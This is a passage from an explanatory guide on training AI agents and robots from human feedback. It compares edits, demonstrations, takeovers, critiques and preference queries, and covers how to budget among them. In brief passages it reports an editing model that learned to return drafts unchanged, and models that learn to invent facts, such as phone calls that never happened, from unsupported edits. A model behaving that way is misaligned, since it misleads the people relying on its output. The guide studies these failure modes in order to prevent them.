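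The trained editing model produced the second kind, returning about 30% of answers unchanged even when the comments named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect the training loss favors copying, because most words in an edited answer also appear in the original. A model that copied the draft to Sam would get 34 of the 40 words right. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to prefer good edits over both kinds of bad edit, and it stopped copying.

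The table shows how the system changed the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model on two automatically scored tests. The margins of error are about 1.5 points.

| Method | Difficult requests (Arena Hard) | Easier requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Editing without comments | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Editing with comments | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Editing with comments, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

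The editing model did well on easier requests without being told what was wrong, but it seems to have needed the comments on difficult ones, although the differences are small. A larger system scored 92.7 on the difficult requests by writing eight drafts, using up to 16 useful comments on each and picking the best result. Across 44 requests, people preferred its edited answer 16 times and the original model's answer 7 times, a difference that could still be chance.

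Training on the larger system's output also improved first answers. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on difficult requests rose from 85.0 to 88.4 without any editing step. Part of that gain presumably came from picking the best of several drafts.

### When the editor knows something the learner doesn't

Suppose the staff member also adds "as we discussed on the phone" to Sam's email. The addition is true, but the agent has no record of the call. If it trains on the edited email, it may learn to mention phone calls that never happened.

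Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) report in *Actionable Feedback* that additions like this are common in medicine. They examined clinicians' edits to model-drafted notes from 30,000 patient visits, and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor may have added something they noticed during the examination that nobody said aloud.

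The researchers couldn't publish those notes, so they tested the consequences on artificial edits. They used a large model to change drafts of hospital summaries until they matched summaries clinicians had written. They then trained three smaller models on the results. One model's score for using the medical terms found in the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but its accuracy rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

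Jeong and colleagues largely prevented this by undoing the unsupported changes and keeping the rest. For ten patients, nurse practitioners compared summaries the models wrote before and after training on the edits. The summaries were less faithful to the patient's records in eight cases after training on all the edits, but at least as faithful in nine after training on the filtered edits.

Filtering out personal taste was harder. The model that sorted the edits agreed with experts about 78% of the time on whether the records supported a change, at least on drafts from one of the three models. It agreed with them only 52% of the time on whether a change reflected one clinician's preference or a general improvement, and the experts often disagreed among themselves. A specialist who doesn't know the reason for an edit may be unable to tell whether other people would want it.

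### What people do instead of editing

People often reject an answer without editing it. In the coding sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, users deleted 29.8% of the code agents wrote but directly rewrote only about 3%. A developer who trained only on rewritten code would miss most of what users rejected.

Keeping the work isn't clear approval either. When agents wrote almost all the code in a session, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when users wrote some of it themselves. Yet the sessions with almost all agent-written code introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line of saved code. The agents may have had easier tasks in those sessions, but the figures also fit with users checking less carefully.

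Edit records are most misleading when someone gives up on a draft and writes their own version elsewhere. A system that records only edits made in its own window will count zero edits to the abandoned draft, which is the best possible score. Baumann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by linking each session to the code that the user eventually saved, but their records can still omit abandoned sessions. If these made up a further 20% of sessions and each deserved a success rating of zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

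| What the person does | Signs in the log | How to use it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a draft that is merely good enough | Little or no editing within seconds, sometimes followed by changes days later | Treat as unlabelled unless there is evidence that they read it |
| Repairs the surface and leaves the plan | Scattered changes to wording or single lines, then another request about the same problem | Use as a preference, not as a demonstration |
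| Gives up and rewrites elsewhere | No edits, and almost none of the draft in what they finally send or save | Treat as a rejection, and use their own version as a demonstration if it is available |
| Adds something the learner couldn't know | New facts, names or figures that appear nowhere in the learner's input | Remove the addition, or give the learner the missing information |

These signs are only suggestive. A user may accept a draft within seconds because it is excellent, or make a second request because they changed their mind. Reading a few dozen cases of each kind will show how often the obvious interpretation is wrong.

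### When to ask for a reason

The main advantage of edits is that they take people no extra effort, and asking for a reason after every edit would remove it. A spelling correction needs no explanation, but it makes sense to ask for one line when the answer would change how the developer uses the edit. This happens when someone adds a new fact, discards a whole draft, or keeps making a change that could be either personal taste or a general rule.

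A model can also guess the reason for an edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes a system that infers the preference behind a user's edits and applies it to later answers. The system outperformed the alternatives on two writing tasks, again with a simulated user. With real users, it could show its guess for them to confirm or correct, which takes less effort than writing an explanation.

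From the edit to Sam's email, the agent might guess that the shop wants a friendlier tone with everyone. If the staff member replies "only with regular customers", the agent should keep writing "Dear" to people the shop hasn't dealt with before. It couldn't have learned this from the six changed words.

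## Choosing and combining channels on a fixed budget

An edit with a one-line reason combines two channels. Most projects could combine more, but they have limited hours to divide among the channels. It makes sense to start by ruling out those that can't work for this task and this person.

### Six questions to ask first

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person do the task? | Start with demonstrations | Rely on critiques or comparisons |
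| Can they recognise a bad result? | Critiques and edits are possible | Use demonstrations, automatic tests or a different teacher |
| Can they judge a step without knowing what follows? | Per-step corrections | Takeovers, or critiques that name the first error |
| Are mistakes reversible, and is it safe to let them happen? | Let the learner act, and correct what it does | Demonstrations, including some of recoveries, or practice in a simulator |
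| Can they put what they want into words the learner can use? | Critiques | Demonstrations, takeovers or edits |
| Does the learner already do well? | Critiques and edits of finished work | Demonstrations if it fails from the start; takeovers or per-step corrections if it starts well and then drifts |

The first question, whether the available people can do the task themselves, rules out the most channels, because demonstrations, per-step corrections and takeovers all require someone who knows the right action. A shop assistant who can't program can't supply any of them for a programming task, however low their wage. People may overestimate their ability, so it helps to have them try ten tasks and count the successes.

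If a person can do the task but can't tell good work from bad, demonstrations are the only safe choice. If they can't do either, more of their feedback won't help.

How much harm a mistake can do depends on what the learner has access to. In a copy of the online shop's software, the agent can break anything without harm. If it can issue real refunds, a critique written afterwards won't bring the money back. The developer could let it practise on the copy and require approval for every real refund.

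The last three answers can change during a project. A learner that made no use of critiques in the first week may use them effectively after more training, and takeovers become less useful once it rarely needs help.

For a developer training the shop's agent, the answers suggest starting with demonstrations, then using takeovers in a test copy, with critiques for finished patches. Someone teaching a robot to pick up eggs would also start with demonstrations and takeovers but have little use for critiques, because it is hard to describe how firmly to grip.

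### Why demonstrations and labels can beat either alone

STAGGER, the algorithm that asks for one label per attempt, is good value when labels are cheap and mistakes are easy to repair. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, puts demonstrations first. It discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a demonstration, then runs STAGGER on those that remain. Ignoring constants, the expected loss is at most the smaller of

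R × log B* / n and u × T × log B′ / N

As before, R is the maximum return, u the recovery cost, T the number of steps, n the number of demonstrations and N the number of labels. B′ is the number of candidates left after the demonstrations. B* is the number of policies one could build by following a different candidate at each step, which can be far larger than the original number of candidates. Apart from the size of B*, the guarantee is about as good as that of the better source alone.

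The combination can also do much better than either source. Li and Zhang show this with an imaginary walk along a cliff, which has three kinds of place:

- On the edge, the right action usually keeps the learner on the edge, but occasionally takes it to a safe slope. Any other action sends it over the cliff, which ends its chances.
- On the slope, the right action leads back to the edge. Any other action leads to a rest area.
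- In the rest area, a learner that doesn't know the way out stays there until the attempt ends.

The teacher makes no mistakes, so no demonstration includes the rest area. In the simulation, the edge has 200 places, the slope has 1,000, and an attempt lasts 100 steps. The teacher spends about seven of them on the slope. If each visit is to a random place, ten demonstrations will show the right action for about 99% of the edge, but covering 80% of the slope will take about 220. Even then, the learner would get stuck in the rest area in roughly four attempts out of five, because it passes through about seven places on the slope in each attempt and a fifth of the slope is still missing from the demonstrations.

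Labels alone fail for the opposite reason. An untrained learner keeps falling off the cliff, so it is slow to reach the places where it needs labels. With both sources, a few demonstrations teach it to stay on the edge, and one label teaches it how to leave the rest area. It can then succeed with very little information about the slope.

In the simulation, one label used as much of the budget as one recorded action. Starting with eight demonstrations (800 recorded actions) and using the rest of the budget for labels gave much better results than using the whole budget for either alone. Two demonstrations were too few, because the learner still had to discover much of the edge for itself.

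Li and Zhang designed this problem to favour a mixture, but its practical lesson is that labels are most useful where many different mistakes lead to the same situation. The shop's agent might open the printing file for many reasons, and "leave this file and open the storage file" is the right response whatever the reason.

The benefit was smaller in the MuJoCo simulations of moving bodies. Li and Zhang tried mixtures in which an eighth, a quarter or half of the labels went to demonstrations. When both kinds of label cost the same, the mixture did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When labels on the learner's own steps cost twice as much, a mixture with a suitable share of demonstrations did better than either source alone on all four tasks. However, they tried three mixtures and only one version of each single source, so the mixture had more chances to do well.

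### Learning one goal from several kinds of feedback

A policy can copy a demonstration or a label but not a ranking. One solution is to train a reward model, which scores trajectories, on all the feedback together.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a person teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person guides the arm through the whole motion, later pushes it to correct the angle, and then ranks several of its attempts. The method treats each kind of input as a comparison. Demonstrations and corrections should score higher than slightly altered copies of themselves, and a ranking already consists of comparisons. The robot then calculates the trajectory with the highest score, without trial and error.

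In simulations and a user study, this robot learned tasks more accurately than robots using earlier methods, especially tasks its designers hadn't anticipated. The earlier methods also used different learning algorithms, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from combining types of feedback. The method can also mislead the robot when the person is clumsy, since a smoother copy of a shaky demonstration might be better than the original.

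*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares the channels more directly, although with simulated teachers. The researchers generated 10,000 examples of each of six feedback types, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They trained a separate reward model on each type, then used each model to train a policy. No type was best in all ten environments. Descriptions, which score a kind of state and action, usually did well, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

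Averaging the scores from all six reward models worked as well as the best single feedback type in one running task. In a walking task, it did no better than a typical single type, despite using six times as much feedback. On a fixed budget, each type would have had only a sixth as much data. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

The accuracy of the reward models was also a poor predictor of how well the resulting policies performed. In a simulated humanoid, some policies performed almost as well as the expert even though their reward models matched the true reward poorly. A team comparing mixtures should therefore test the trained learner.

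### Adding the robot's own practice

The most impressive results from mixing channels come from Recap, a method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then on demonstrations of the particular task. Recap adds four steps:

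1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and take over during some of them.
2. A second model learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. The system tags each action "positive" if it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set amount, and "negative" otherwise. Actions by people always get a positive tag.
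4. The robot trains on all the data with the tags visible. When it works, it always receives the positive tag.

The tags let the robot train on its own failures without learning to repeat them. On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on task demonstrations but before any practice.

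That comparison doesn't separate the effect of takeovers from the effect of practice, and practice alone can achieve a lot. In a simpler T-shirt task, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised completions per hour by 50%. In another version, where the collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts, also without takeovers, brought the robot to 97% success. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't try. They don't expect takeovers to improve finer points such as speed.

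It's also unclear whether more demonstrations would have done as well for the same human effort. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human takeovers. If each supervised attempt lasted ten minutes, the limit in the tests, someone would have had to watch for 120 hours across both rounds. People also judged the outcomes and reset the scene. Two other ways of learning from the same T-shirt data did much worse, so the training method mattered too.

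Treating every human action as positive is convenient but risky, because people's corrections are often no better than the robot's own actions, as in *Q-OIL*. A team with less skilled operators could instead score the operators' actions the same way it scores the robot's.

### Letting the learner choose the next question

Instead of fixing the mixture in advance, a learner can estimate which question would tell it most. For a given question, the expected information is

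uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the goal were known

The household robot described earlier thinks its owner is equally likely to want speed or to want to spare the carpet. If it asks which of the two routes the owner prefers, its uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits. Even if the robot knew the goal, 0.68 bits would remain, because the owner sometimes picks the worse route. Asking would therefore give it 0.30 bits of information about the goal. If the owner chooses the detour, asking again would give 0.23 bits, and after a second such answer, asking a third time would give 0.11. In a room with no carpet, the question would give no information about the goal.

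The second term also steers the learner away from questions that people can't answer. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car asking whether it should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The answer is unpredictable only because the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart.

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) used the same measure to choose between channels. The robot could request a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two trajectories, or a thumbs up or down. In three of four simulated tasks, it asked for a demonstration first and mostly for choices after that. The fourth task didn't allow demonstrations, so the robot asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to choices.

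When all 20 questions had to start from the same situation, this robot learned faster than robots limited to one channel. A second demonstration from the same starting point is likely to repeat the first, so a robot that can switch channels does better to ask for another kind of feedback. However, the simulated teacher always gave the best answer it could find, and the robot assumed that people are equally reliable in every channel.

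Callaghan also gave the channels costs of 20, 15, 10 and 5, and the robot then asked for a thumbs up or down more often. However, it divided the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, which is a poor rule for a fixed budget. A demonstration that takes 30 minutes costs 7.5 times as much as a critique that takes 4. The logarithm reduces this to a factor of 2.5 if the costs are in minutes, and to 1.4 if they are in seconds. Dividing by the cost itself avoids the problem:

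chance of getting an answer × expected information / cost

People may ignore some kinds of request, so the chance of getting an answer matters. The method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) accounts for both this chance and the effort of answering. It first picks the situations most worth asking about, then the form of feedback. In simulation, it needed relatively little feedback to learn which side effects to avoid.

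A simpler policy is to collect demonstrations first and ask questions afterwards. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their model of human choices, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the learner can choose more informative questions after seeing one. In their simulations, one demonstration and ten comparison questions taught the robot about as much as 20 to 35 comparison questions alone.

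Poor demonstrations weaken this advantage. On a simulated reaching task, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, probably because the demonstrations were hard to perform well and made the robot confident in the wrong goal. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, participants preferred a system that used one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one that used five demonstrations. But they didn't find it significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

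These calculations need a list of possible goals, which nobody has for a coding agent. A developer can replace expected information with a cruder estimate, such as how many different kinds of failure the last few hours spent on each channel helped fix.

### Deciding when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's cost from its expected information and stop when the result is negative for every question. If each question about the carpet has a cost equivalent to 0.2 bits, the robot will ask twice, get the answer "detour" both times and stop.

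This rule counts knowledge of the goal as valuable in itself, but the owner cares about what the robot does. In a house with no carpets, the robot can take the short route everywhere without learning whether the owner would want a carpet protected. Under an *entropy-based* stopping rule, the learner stops collecting feedback when it is sure enough of the goal, while under a *regret-based* rule it stops when its policy is probably good enough, whatever the goal turns out to be.

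Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, measure regret as

(best possible score − learner's score) / (best possible score − score from acting at random)

A regret of 0 means the policy is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The learner calculates this for many goals that fit the feedback so far. It stops when regret is below a chosen limit for at least 95% of them.

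They tested the two rules in a small simulated grid world, along with a third that stops when the policy no longer changes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A score of 1 means the rule always recognised when the learner had enough feedback and never stopped too soon.

| Feedback | Regret-based | Entropy-based | Policy stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
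| Comparisons | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Corrections | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Switching the robot off | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The regret-based rule beat the entropy-based one for every channel, but it was reliable only with demonstrations. The scores are averages over many settings, some of them unreasonable. For example, the limit on regret went up to 1.5, which would allow a policy worse than acting at random. Well-chosen settings might produce better scores.

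Both rules also rely on the learner's beliefs, so either can stop too early if those beliefs are wrong about the person's options or reliability. If the budget allows testing, success on new tasks is a safer measure. For a target of 90% success, 29 successes in a row are enough to reject a lower rate with 95% confidence. A team can also stop earlier if another batch of feedback is unlikely to be worth its cost.

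### Dividing 40 hours

Suppose a developer has 40 hours to train the shop's agent. For illustration, assume that a demonstration takes 30 minutes, a takeover 6 minutes including watching time, and a critique 4 minutes. The developer could then collect either of these:

- 80 demonstrations
- 20 demonstrations (10 hours), 200 takeovers (20 hours) and 150 critiques (10 hours)

The first plan shows more tasks from start to finish. If 2% of tasks involve a certain kind of bug, 80 demonstrations have an 80% chance of including it, compared with 33% for 20 demonstrations. But none of the 80 is likely to show what to do after opening the wrong file.

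The second plan provides 200 recoveries from the agent's own mistakes and 150 critiques of its finished work. If the critiques cover 150 different tasks, there is a 95% chance that at least one concerns the rare bug. The person writing that critique might locate the fault, but the agent would still have to work out the fix.

Both plans can begin with the same 20 demonstrations, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them for the first ten hours. They can then train the agent, watch it attempt new tasks and see how it fails before deciding. The second plan is the better default if the agent usually starts well, because the next 60 demonstrations would mostly repeat steps it already gets right.

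The figure of 200 takeovers is optimistic, because each one gets more expensive as the agent improves. Its price is

watching time per attempt / share of attempts that need a takeover + time in control

Six minutes is correct if the developer watches each attempt for two minutes, takes over in half of them and then spends two minutes in control.

| Share of attempts that need a takeover | Minutes per takeover | Takeovers in 20 hours |
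|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 200 |
| 25% | 10 | 120 |
| 10% | 22 | 54 |

At some point it becomes quicker to let the agent finish and then critique the patch. The time per critique needs adjusting too, because some revisions miss the critic's point. At the 57% success rate from the experiment with Reddit summaries, a usable critique would take 7 minutes instead of 4, and ten hours would yield about 86 of them.

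The developer can check these assumptions with a short pilot. They might collect 20 takeovers and 30 critiques, timing each one. This would take 4 hours if the assumed times are right.

| What the pilot shows | How to change the plan |
|---|---|
| Most failures begin in the first few steps | Move takeover hours to demonstrations |
| Failures cluster in one kind of task | Demonstrate that kind of task |
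| The developer often can't rescue the attempt | Take over earlier, or start demonstrations from those mistakes |
| A takeover costs nearly as much as a demonstration | Critique finished attempts instead |
| Revisions fix no more faults with critiques than without | Drop critiques, which frees ten hours for 20 demonstrations or up to 100 takeovers |
| The agent's patches work but need small changes | Save the developer's edits, which cost almost nothing extra |

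The pilot probably won't show directly which channel improves the agent most. If two versions each attempt 100 tasks and succeed about half the time, a difference of less than 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Prices, rescue rates and the number of faults fixed are easier to measure with so little data.

The plans also leave no time for final testing. Automatic tests can handle most of this testing for code, but a robotics team might need to reserve several hours to run trials and reset the scene.

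### When the person can't do the task

If the teacher is the shop assistant, they can't give demonstrations or take over. It would probably be better to spend 30 of the 40 hours on 450 critiques and the other 10 on something that reveals what the assistant misses than to spend all 40 on critiques. The full 40 hours would produce 600 critiques, but many would report the same visible symptoms because the assistant can't see the code.

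One option is to hire a developer. If developers cost three times as much per hour, the money for the last ten hours would buy 3 hours and 20 minutes of a developer's time, enough for six half-hour demonstrations. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If each comparison took the assistant four minutes, those comparisons would take 40 to 100 minutes, while a developer's demonstration would cost the same as 90 minutes of the assistant's time. The first few demonstrations might therefore be worth the price, but many more would be hard to justify.

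Another option is to spend those hours following up work that the assistant has already approved. Half an hour per case would allow 20 checks, such as whether refunds requested a month later still have the right dates. These checks are more important if nobody can do the task, because the agent has to find solutions through practice and the assistant's approval may be its only reward.
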